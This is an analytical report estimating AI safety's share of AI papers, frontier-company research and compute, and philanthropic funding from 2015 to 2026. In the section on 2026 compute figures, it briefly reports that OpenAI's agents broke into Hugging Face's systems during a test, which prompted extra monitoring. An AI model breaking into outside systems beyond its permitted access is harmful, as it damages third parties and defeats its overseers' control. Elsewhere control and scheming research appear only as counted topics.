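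*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers, the nearest thing to a numerator for safety's share of AI papers. It has no matching total for all AI papers. Dividing by ETO's 1.8 million articles gives about 0.2%, but this only indicates the scale, because the two counts come from different databases and cover different years.

The figure of 4,000 safety papers is almost certainly too low. The tracker found more than 2,300 safety papers at three conferences that accept 20% to 30% of submissions, which would mean roughly 8,000 to 12,000 safety submissions. Many of those would be papers resubmitted after a rejection, so the number of different papers is smaller. Even 12,000 would be about 0.65% of ETO's total, so narrow safety work is probably less than 1% of all AI papers. Based on headcounts, the share of AI researchers doing technical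 safety work is also between 0.1% and 1%.

The choice of what to count matters as much for preprints as it does elsewhere. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how research directions in the field began and spread, uses a proxy count of arXiv papers on RLHF that rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The 2025 count is more than twice the 744 safety papers of every kind that the tracker found at its three conferences that year. The genealogy attributes the rise to RLHF becoming standard practice and ceasing to be a safety topic. Counting those papers as safety research would show very fast growth, most of it due to developers adopting a useful training method.

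Other classification schemes would raise the count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini model to sort papers on "AI safety & reliability" into eight groups, including one for testing and evaluation that covers performance benchmarking. A new mathematics benchmark could count as safety research under that rule. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) grouped AI papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic and found that safety and robustness grew fastest in both papers and citations. This agrees with the direction of the other counts, but it doesn't give safety's share of AI papers.

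Safety's share of AI preprints on arXiv would not be hard to estimate. *The Guardrail* already uses a language model to filter new preprints for safety relevance every day, so recording how many papers it screens, as well as how many it keeps, would give the share for recent months. For past years, a random sample would do. If safety were 0.5% of AI preprints, a sample of 10,000 from one year would contain about 50 safety papers, give or take about 14. A sample of 2,000 would contain about ten, too few to tell a real doubling from chance.

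The series would have a break in October 2025, when arXiv restricted uploads of review, survey and position papers in computer science after a surge of reviews that appeared to be machine-written. If safety researchers write more position papers than other AI researchers do, the restriction would lower safety's share of preprints without any change in research.

### Who writes the safety papers

The tracker's makers searched the full text of safety papers for links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link for five of the nine papers from 2019 and for 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve, out of 999 that year. About 600 papers across all years have a link, so roughly a third of those from 2020–2025 do.

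The fall from 56% to 16% is large, even allowing for how little can be concluded from nine papers, though the makers describe it as slight. They estimate that the search missed around 10% of the links, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. A bigger risk is that the list omits recently founded safety groups, whose papers would then appear to come from outside the field.

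Safety papers with a visible link to the dedicated organisations or funders rose from 5 of 2,701 accepted papers (0.2%) in 2019 to at least 150 of 11,979 (1.3%) in 2026. Safety papers without such a link rose from 4 (0.1%) to 804 (6.7%). Most of the rise in safety's conference share therefore comes from people with no visible connection to the organisations that set out to build the field.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is acknowledged as a funder in 120 of the papers, about 5%. The next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. The organisations that led the most papers were MATS (48), the Canadian AI institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42), though the makers say they applied a looser rule to Mila than to companies. OpenAI has at least one author on 74 papers and Anthropic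 on 51, but other organisations led many of these.

Acknowledgements probably understate the influence of the dedicated field. A student might take a safety course, change subject and publish two years later with a university grant, and the paper's acknowledgements would show no link to the field. A university researcher might take up a problem that a safety organisation defined. On the other hand, many of the 804 papers may have been written without any such influence. When millions of people began using chatbots, ways of breaking their safeguards became an obvious subject for anyone working on language models.

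The change in topics suggests that the second explanation accounts for much of the growth. According to *Whose Safety?*, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, restricting and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason, fell from 18% to under 1%. The 2020 figure for agent foundations represents only six papers, so it is imprecise, but the direction of the change is clear.

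Topics tied most closely to catastrophic risk are still rare at these venues. *Whose Safety?* found only 28 papers (1.3% of its safety papers) on control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to cause some), scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk combined. The tracker, which uses somewhat different rules, found 101 papers (4.3%) on the same four topics. In both, researchers mostly chose problems well suited to standard machine learning methods. About 94% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* relied on automated metrics, and about 1% studied people.

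Opinions differ on the value of this growth. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* argues that most of the papers in its database are not substantive, and that many academics write them to build a reputation and have little interest in reducing the risk of catastrophe. The tracker's makers are less critical. They think that efforts to help the field should now focus more on the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work, and less on increasing the number of papers.

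Both views have some merit, but motive is a poor test of whether a paper belongs in the count. A researcher who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards to get a job has still identified a weakness. Growth from outside the community concerned with severe risks matters more for interpreting the 8.3% share. Papers with a visible link to that community make up closer to 1.3% of machine learning papers, so the share doesn't mean that the community has grown to 8% of the field.

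### What the counts miss

ETO covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions about China's total output from its data. Including the missing articles would probably lower the safety share, because Chinese authors' English-language articles have a safety share of 1.5%, about half the worldwide figure. If there were, say, 500,000 Chinese-language AI articles with the same 1.5% share, the worldwide figure would drop from about 3.1% to 2.7%.

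All the counts with usable shares classify papers from their titles and abstracts. They miss a paper that tests a model for deception in its fifth section but mentions only accuracy in its abstract. They can also include a paper whose abstract overstates its work on safety. In *Whose Safety?*, one author checked the papers on which the study's two language models disagreed about the first pass. The author sided with the second model in 18 of 30 cases, and in all 18 the study had wrongly kept the paper. The first pass was meant to err toward inclusion, and the second step removed many of these borderline papers.

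Much safety work appears on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and company websites and never becomes a conference paper, so paper counts can miss it. Readers of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* pointed out that its database had missed two papers from Transformer Circuits, the site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, and everything from Distill, an online journal known for interpretability work. Such gaps affect the dedicated field most, so the share of safety papers linked to it, 16%, would probably be higher if the counts included posts. They should matter less for the AI total, though companies now describe many of their main models only in technical reports.

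Unpublished company research has a larger effect on the denominator, the total number of AI papers. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis of what the main AI companies publish, noted that none of them publish most of their capabilities work on language models, which would inflate safety's share of their published research.

ETO's data fit that pattern without proving it. Eight companies appear by name in its top ten for both safety and AI articles over 2019–2024, and all of them have a higher safety share than the worldwide 3%:

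| Company | Safety articles | AI articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 241 | 2,673 | 9.0% |
| Amazon | 194 | 2,456 | 7.9% |
| Meta | 124 | 1,746 | 7.1% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 4,641 | 7.0% |
| Nvidia | 83 | 1,614 | 5.1% |
| Tencent | 162 | 3,410 | 4.8% |
| Baidu | 76 | 1,809 | 4.2% |
| Alibaba | 125 | 3,663 | 3.4% |

Selective publishing is only one possible reason. Companies that run AI products for millions of customers have practical reasons to study bias and reliability, which ETO counts as safety. They also publish less of the kind of applied work from universities that makes up the rest of the corpus. Separating these explanations would require data on the companies' unpublished research, which no database of papers contains.

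## How much of frontier companies' own work is safety

Much of the AI field, such as medical applications, has little influence on how the strongest AI systems behave. The people who could build a dangerous frontier model work at a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and so do many of the people trying to prevent the danger. For severe risks, the most relevant measure is how those companies divide their researchers and computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

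The share of frontier companies' own work that goes to safety could be very different from the worldwide share. Even if well under 1% of the world's AI researchers do technical safety work in the narrow sense, a frontier company could have 10% of its researchers on safety, or almost none. No company publishes the full figures, so outsiders have had to estimate the share from what the companies publish, what employees tell reporters and, in 2026, a few numbers the companies have released.

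### Shares of company publications

In January 2026, for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected research publications from three company websites: 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from an index that starts in 2023. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, used the titles to estimate the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

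The share of work devoted to safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, because people concerned about AI safety generally see Anthropic as the company that takes it most seriously. He concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally.

That conclusion rests on little data. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one post would move a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke notes that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. He also warns that a paper in DeepMind's index and a post on OpenAI's front page represent different amounts of work.

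Readers of a cross-posted version pointed out that Finke's program had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment site, the only place many of its safety posts appear. Finke agreed that a second version should include the site. Without those posts, Anthropic's decline could mean that its safety researchers are publishing elsewhere.

Unpublished capabilities research affects the results for all three companies. One commenter thought this makes the question impossible to answer from public data, whereas Finke had expected successful results to come out after about six months.

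Selective publishing can greatly distort how much of a company's research appears to be on safety. Suppose a company completes 1,000 pieces of research in a year, 100 of them on safety, and publishes half of the safety work but only 5% of the rest. Readers see 50 safety papers and 45 others, so safety appears to be 53% of the company's research when it is 10%. If the company publishes 10% of its other work the next year, perhaps because it has more products to promote, the visible share drops to 36% although the research hasn't changed. Finke suggests a similar explanation for Anthropic's decline.

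Selective publishing probably inflates the visible safety share, but other factors reduce it. DeepMind safety researchers whom Finke knows told him that it had become harder to get resources or permission to publish. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which makes safety's share of its papers look smaller.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers more papers. It found 383 safety and reliability papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between January 2020 and March 2025, and 795 by six American universities. The same table lists 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers as "All Generative AI", but those rows exclude the safety papers, since all four numbers add up to the study's total of 9,439. Safety papers are therefore 383 of the companies' 2,540 papers, or 15%, rather than the 18% that dividing by 2,157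 would give. The universities' share is 11.5%. When the researchers split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, the shares were 16% for companies and 12% for universities.

These percentages are much higher than the 3% to 9% that ETO's data gave for individual companies, partly because the denominator includes only generative AI papers and partly because the study defines safety broadly, counting methods that make a model more helpful as well. With credit split by author, Google DeepMind (which here includes the rest of Google) and Microsoft account for 88% of the company papers. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 8%, so the company figure is a poor guide to those two firms, which people compare most often.

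The same study found signs that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. It cites press reports that DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons, which could raise safety's share of the research it publishes.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted only research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, which is close to the narrow sense of safety. They found 80 papers by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They did not count the companies' other papers, so their data give no safety share, but they do show which kinds of safety work companies publish:

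| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking, honesty, safety by design and unlearning | 10 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety, and control of untrusted models | 0 |

Human feedback, the largest topic, is also the one most useful to a company's products, so whether it counts as safety research is disputed. Leaving out its papers would cut the total from 80 to 49 and could lower a company's safety share by more than a third.

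The count of safety papers is incomplete. Arthur Conmy, commenting on Stein-Perlman's (2024) *IAPS*, a forum post about the study, wrote that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep some safety research private, for example to avoid teaching attackers how to get around their defences.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

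The best-known figure for safety's share of a company's resources comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, though people often remember it as 20% of all the company's computing power. Suppose OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its July 2023 chips for four years, and its total capacity had then grown 3.3-fold a year, the rate Stanford HAI gives for AI computing capacity worldwide. The chips set aside would have been 6% of the total after one year, about 2% after two and 0.6% after three. OpenAI's own growth may have been faster or slower.

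The team didn't know how to interpret the promise. According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody had said whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

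OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but Leike wrote publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Most of the sources said the trouble worsened after the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start.

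Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it still stood. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it also described the new effort as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, the pledge requires much less new research than most readers assumed in 2023.

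Taken literally, OpenAI's pledge gives the company until July 2027 to meet it. OpenAI has not published how much compute it has used toward the pledge so far, so outsiders can't tell how close it is. Because the pledge doesn't define which compute counts and can be judged only after four years, it is of little use for measuring safety's share in the meantime.

### Safety teams and the staff around them

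Outsiders know roughly how large some safety teams are, but not how many other researchers those companies employ. McAleese's 2025 list gives 40 safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, though the DeepMind figure may be too low. OpenAI's Superalignment team had 25 members, but other teams at the company worked on the safety of current models.

Departures are easier to find, because they make news. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, including co-founder John Schulman. Losing senior people matters, partly because they argue for their team's budget. Kahn's sources said that after Sutskever left, nobody on the team had enough influence to win it more compute.

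A list of safety staff who left a company can't show whether safety's share of its staff fell, because it leaves out new hires, people who moved between teams, and departures from capabilities teams. A yearly headcount of safety and other research staff would reflect all of these changes.

### Compute figures from 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports how the company divides its compute. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. Safety's share was about 12% in the part of that research and development driven by AI systems.

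This figure is more informative than the publication counts because it includes unpublished work and has a matching denominator, but it covers only one company for one week. A large training run can use so much compute that the share could be quite different in a week without one. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers both estimates conservative. Anthropic also notes that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on chips.

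If Anthropic's total research compute includes the AI-driven work, that work can account for at most about half of it, because safety's 12% share of the work would otherwise exceed 6% of the total. If the AI-driven work accounts for a fifth, safety gets about 4.5% of the remaining compute.

OpenAI released a different kind of figure in August 2026, also 20%. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, the company began monitoring its riskiest work more closely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, explains that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the work it covers. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this is not 20% of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, although its own headline says AI companies are devoting 20% of their resources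 to alignment.

| Figure | Percentage of what | Numerator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years | Superintelligence alignment, later described as AI safety |
| OpenAI, 2026: about 20% | Compute for the monitored work, before monitoring | Monitoring |
| Anthropic, 2026: about 6% | AI research compute in one week | Safety work |
| Anthropic, 2026: about 12% | Compute for AI-driven AI research in the same week | Safety work |

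A 20% overhead means that monitoring uses one sixth, or about 17%, of the monitored work's total compute. Its share of all OpenAI's compute depends on how much work OpenAI monitors. If the monitored work used a quarter of the company's compute before monitoring, monitoring would be about 5% of the new total. Monitoring is also mainly part of operating powerful models. It protects people but may produce no reusable research findings, so a count of safety research should list it separately.

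Pauses in training can also change the safety share. That summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. The safety share measured then would probably have been unusually high, partly because capabilities work had shrunk. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if companies agree to slow down.

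### What AI agents do to headcounts

Counting safety researchers works best when each researcher at a company does roughly as much as another, which is becoming less true as AI agents take over more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

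Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, concludes from the code figures that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree with him.

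If agents help safety and capabilities researchers equally, safety's share of the staff remains a fair guide to its share of the output. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. Suppose 10% of a company's researchers work on safety. If agents double the safety researchers' output but quadruple everyone else's, safety produces about 5% of the research. If agents instead quadruple the safety researchers' output and double everyone else's, safety produces about 18%, although its share of the staff is still 10%.

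AI agents may help safety research a lot where a task has a clear score. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each attempt closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

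That experiment would hardly show up in a headcount of safety researchers. It is also less impressive than the two percentages suggest. The agents worked about ten times as many hours as the two people would have in an ordinary week. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Much alignment research has no agreed way to score results, so it's hard to say how much agents would speed it up.

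Agents now far outnumber the people in these counts. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. Anthropic puts 26% of its AI research and development at the "leads" level, at which Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, up from below 1% in February. If 12% of the agents worked on safety, in line with safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research, that would be 3,600 agents, about six times McAleese's worldwide count of technical safety researchers for 2025. An agent is not equivalent to a researcher, so the two counts can't meaningfully be added, but staff counts alone are not enough to measure a field that can start thousands of agents within hours.

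Headcount is still useful as a rough measure of how much human judgement goes into safety work, since Anthropic reports that people remain better than its models at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. Compute gives a better idea of how many experiments get run. If a company kept the same number of safety researchers but cut the chips their agents run on, only the compute figure would change.

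### The disclosure that would make the share measurable

The most useful single number would be safety's share of a company's research compute over a full year, published by every frontier company using the same definition. Anthropic has come closest, and Business Today reports that it wants other companies to publish comparable measurements regularly, though it acknowledges that no standard method exists. A usable standard would have to settle several points:

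- **The denominator.** It should include compute for training, experiments and research agents, and exclude compute that serves customers. A company with a popular chatbot would otherwise appear to neglect safety simply because it has many users.
- **Work with two purposes.** Training on human feedback, robustness and similar work should have its own line, so that readers can calculate a strict share and a generous one.
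- **Monitoring.** This also needs its own line, as a cost of running models safely.
- **Staff.** Companies should report the number of FTEs in safety research and in all research at the end of each year, using the same categories as for compute.
- **Absolute amounts.** Companies should report these alongside the shares. Those that consider their total compute a trade secret could publish an index, with the first year set at 100.

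Outsiders could also use these figures to check whether a company meets proposals that a third of research budgets go to safety. There is currently no agreement on which total that third should be measured against.

Someone outside the company would need to check the numbers, because the people who decide whether a project counts as safety have an interest in the answer. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor key metrics such as these. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which are to assess the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Reviewing how OpenAI allocates compute and staff would add modestly to that work, and could also show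 how much of its 2023 pledge it has fulfilled.

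## Philanthropic grants beside AI investment, 2015 to 2026

Philanthropic funders disclose more about their spending than frontier companies do, so outsiders can trace grants further back than any other part of safety funding. The table below compares the available totals with private AI investment, which Stanford HAI takes from Quid's records. The safety totals use the narrow sense of safety, but most of them include policy work and training as well as research. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

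| Year | Safety money ($ million) | What the safety figure counts | Private AI investment ($ billion) | Safety money as % of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.3 | Spending by safety organisations and company safety teams | Under 25.4 | Over 0.013% |
| 2016 | 6.6 | Same | Under 33.8 | Over 0.019% |
| 2017 | 10.5 | Same, as a forecast | 25.7 | 0.041% |
| 2018 | – | – | 43.1 | – |
| 2019 | 40 | Open Philanthropy's average grants for 2017–2019, plus a guess for other donors | 58.2 | 0.069% |
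| 2020 | 10 to 50 | Rough estimate of all spending | 73.8 | 0.014% to 0.068% |
| 2021 | – | – | 145.4 | – |
| 2022 | 94 | Open Philanthropy without policy and evaluations, plus the FTX Future Fund | 113.0 | 0.083% |
| 2023 | 80 | Open Philanthropy and two smaller funds | 104.3 | 0.077% |
| 2024 | 111 | Eight funders and a small remainder, mostly from public records | 151.5 | 0.073% |
| 2024 | 168 | Coefficient Giving's own commitments | 151.5 | 0.111% |
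| 2025 | 351 | Coefficient Giving's own commitments | 344.7 | 0.102% |
| 2025 | About 550 | Eleven funders | 344.7 | 0.16% |
| 2026 | Over 1,000 | Coefficient Giving's expected commitments | No total yet | – |
| 2026 | About 1,800 | Eleven funders, expected | No total yet | – |

For 2015 and 2016, the investment column gives corporate investment, which is larger than private investment, so the true percentages are higher than those shown. The safety figures for 2015 to 2017 share one definition, the three rows for Coefficient Giving's commitments share another, and the two eleven-funder rows cover the same funders. Comparisons between these groups, or with any other row, partly reflect a change of method.

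### The early estimates

The usual estimate of total AI safety spending in 2017 is about $9 million. McAleese gives this figure in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* and credits it to a 2017 post from the Centre for Effective Altruism, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. But in that post, Seb Farquhar forecast $10.5 million. His total may include $1 million that he assumed for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, and without it the total would be $9.5 million. He was writing in February and called the data for that year "a very loose guess".

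Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Spending roughly doubled in each of the next two years, and by 2016 more than 50 organisations had a safety programme. Farquhar also counted safety researchers at companies, at a very rough $300,000 each. Later grant totals leave them out. A researcher who moved from a charity to Google DeepMind therefore raised Farquhar's total without adding to the amount of safety work.

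Farquhar counted money in the year the work took place, which lowers his early figures. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with risks from AI, in 2015. That is three times what Farquhar counted for the whole field that year. He assumed that the researchers FLI supported spent none of their grants in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

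Counting grant commitments instead of spending would give a very different result. Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to AI safety by September 2016, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which is more than Farquhar's estimate of what the whole field spent in 2016. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and $3.75 million to MIRI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Those two grants equal 0.131% of that year's private AI investment, a higher fraction than Coefficient Giving's commitments reached in 2025. Safety funding has therefore fallen relative to AI investment since 2017 if those grants are the right starting point, but risen if Farquhar's $10.5 million is.

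The investment figures for those years are also uncertain. AI Impacts, a research group that republished Farquhar's post, put equity deals with AI start-ups at about $5 billion in 2016, growing around 50% a year. At that rate, the deals would have totaled about $7.5 billion in 2017, less than a third of Quid's figure, and Farquhar's forecast would be 0.14% of that total.

The $40 million for 2019 comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and its donors supplied most of the early money for AI safety. Because Open Philanthropy often makes grants that last three years or more, 80,000 Hours averaged its grants over 2017 to 2019 instead of using the 2019 total. It then added part of the $30 million a year that it guessed other donors gave to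 long-term causes and to the movement itself, and asked readers to treat the results as extremely rough.

The three-year average of $40 million presumably includes the $30 million for OpenAI, which would add $10 million a year. If a general grant to OpenAI does not count as safety funding, the average would fall to $30 million and the 2019 percentage from 0.069% to 0.052%. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that between $10 million and $50 million went to reducing risk from AI in 2020. Investment had grown by then, so even $50 million is a slightly smaller percentage than the estimate for 2019.

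### Cryptocurrency donations and the FTX Future Fund

FLI received a cryptocurrency donation of $665 million in 2021. The donation shouldn't be counted in a single year's total because FLI will spend it over many years, possibly on several causes. Counting it all in 2021 would put safety money at 0.46% of private AI investment, more than four times Coefficient Giving's percentage for 2025. McAleese left the donation out of his yearly totals and estimated FLI's safety grants for 2024 at only about $5 million.

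FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, in February 2022. McAleese estimates that the fund had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August. The table's $94 million for 2022 could be too high, because some of the $32 million may never have arrived, or too low, because the figure covers only two funders.

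The collapse also removed several hundred million dollars a year in funding that charities had been planning on, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, although that estimate covers other causes besides AI safety. This loss does not appear in a table of past grants because the money had not yet been granted.

Open Philanthropy's giving also fell in 2023. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside count based on the funder's grants database, puts its grants at $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, excluding policy and evaluations. McAleese's 2023 figure is similar, at $46 million. He adds about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, and about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialises in small grants to individuals and new projects. Together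 the three funders gave about $80 million.

### When falling investment raised the percentage

Private AI investment fell by 22% in 2022 and by another 8% in 2023, which raised safety grants as a percentage of investment even without any increase in grants. The $80 million granted in 2023 was 0.077% of that year's investment, but would have been only 0.055% of investment in 2021.

The percentage for 2023 is higher than the 0.069% for 2019 only because investment had fallen from its 2021 peak. Safety funding doubled between 2019 and 2023, while investment rose to 1.8 times its 2019 level. Had investment stayed at its peak, the 2023 percentage would have been lower than in 2019. The rise mostly reflects a bad market for start-ups, so it doesn't show that donors had overtaken investors.

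Grants can shrink as a percentage of AI investment even when investment falls. By the outside count of Open Philanthropy's database, grants fell 30% between 2022 and 2023, much faster than investment, so they went from 0.055% of investment to 0.042%. If investment had held steady, they would have fallen to 0.038% of it.

Since then, AI investment has grown by 45% in 2024 and by 127.5% in 2025, which has held down safety grants as a percentage of investment. Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled in 2025, from $168 million to $351 million, but fell from 0.111% to 0.102% of investment. Its technical safety grants rose from $46 million to $157 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and from 0.030% to 0.046% of investment. If the commitment totals include those grants, the rest of the portfolio grew by only about 60%, which lowered the overall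 percentage.

### Why tallies of the same year disagree

McAleese counted $63.6 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy for 2024, in a table added to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Coefficient Giving now reports $168 million in commitments for that year. The $104 million gap probably has several causes.

The two figures differ in scope because McAleese looked for work on risks from advanced AI, while the funder's total covers technical safety, security and field-building, such as courses, fellowships and help with changing careers. Technical research was the smaller part of that total. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* put it at roughly $50 million, and the letter a year later gave $46 million. Neither is far from McAleese's figure, so a reader who saw only the technical numbers might conclude that he had counted nearly everything.

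Open Philanthropy's public database generally leaves out grants funded by donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that supplies most of its money. Other donors provided about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. If they provided the same share of its AI safety funding, they would account for about $25 million of the gap. The omitted amount will grow, because money from other donors more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million across all causes.

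Outside counts can also stop too early. The *Brief analysis* counted $28 million of Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024, and its projections imply about $34 million for the full year. Open Philanthropy's later figures are 36% to 48% higher than that projection. Using its projection, the *Brief analysis* found that technical grants other than evaluations had fallen 83% since 2022. But Open Philanthropy says that about $25 million of its roughly $50 million went to benchmarks for AI agents. That would leave about $25 million for everything else, and the fall since 2022 would be closer to 60%. Even 60% may be too high, because the outside count's 2022 figure seems to include field-building.

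For 2025, by contrast, the outside estimate is higher. The August 2026 digest of grantmakers gives about $400 million for Coefficient Giving, compared with the funder's own figure of $351 million, probably because the digest's total includes public grants for policy work that the funder's figure leaves out. An outside total can therefore be too low because grants are missing from the database, or too high because it includes more kinds of work.

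Estimates differ most on the total from all funders. McAleese's total of $111.2 million for 2024 includes $13.2 million from SFF and $9.9 million from OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a programme for outside researchers. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropy for climate change, about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was around 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, which is four to seven times McAleese's total and 0.30% to 0.50% of private AI investment.

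The higher estimate is hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's other statements. Its own $168 million would be only 22% to 37% of that total, yet the same article describes Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy. A broader definition that includes AI policy could explain part of the difference. Without a breakdown, the estimate is too uncertain to include in the table, but it suggests that $111 million is too low.

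### Money promised and money paid

A commitment made in 2026 may pay for work in 2028, and organisations differ in how they record such grants. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. These two grants add at least $138 million to commitments in the year the funder approved them, but will pay out about $58 million in the first year if the money is paid in equal yearly amounts.

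The difference between commitments and payments grows when a funder expands quickly. If Coefficient Giving paid out each year's commitments in three equal annual parts, starting in the year it made them, in 2026 it would pay a third of the $168 million from 2024, a third of the $351 million from 2025 and a third of the $1 billion expected for 2026. That comes to about $506 million, or half of the expected 2026 commitments. Payments would keep rising for two more years even if commitments stopped growing after 2026.

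Grants can be measured by commitments, which show what a funder has decided to give, or by payments, which show what safety organisations can spend now. Payments seem the better match for a year's AI investment in principle, but funders rarely publish them. Investment figures have the same problem. Using commitments for grants and money raised for companies at least treats both sides in roughly the same way, as long as every year in the series uses these measures.

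### Adding up the funders for 2025 and 2026

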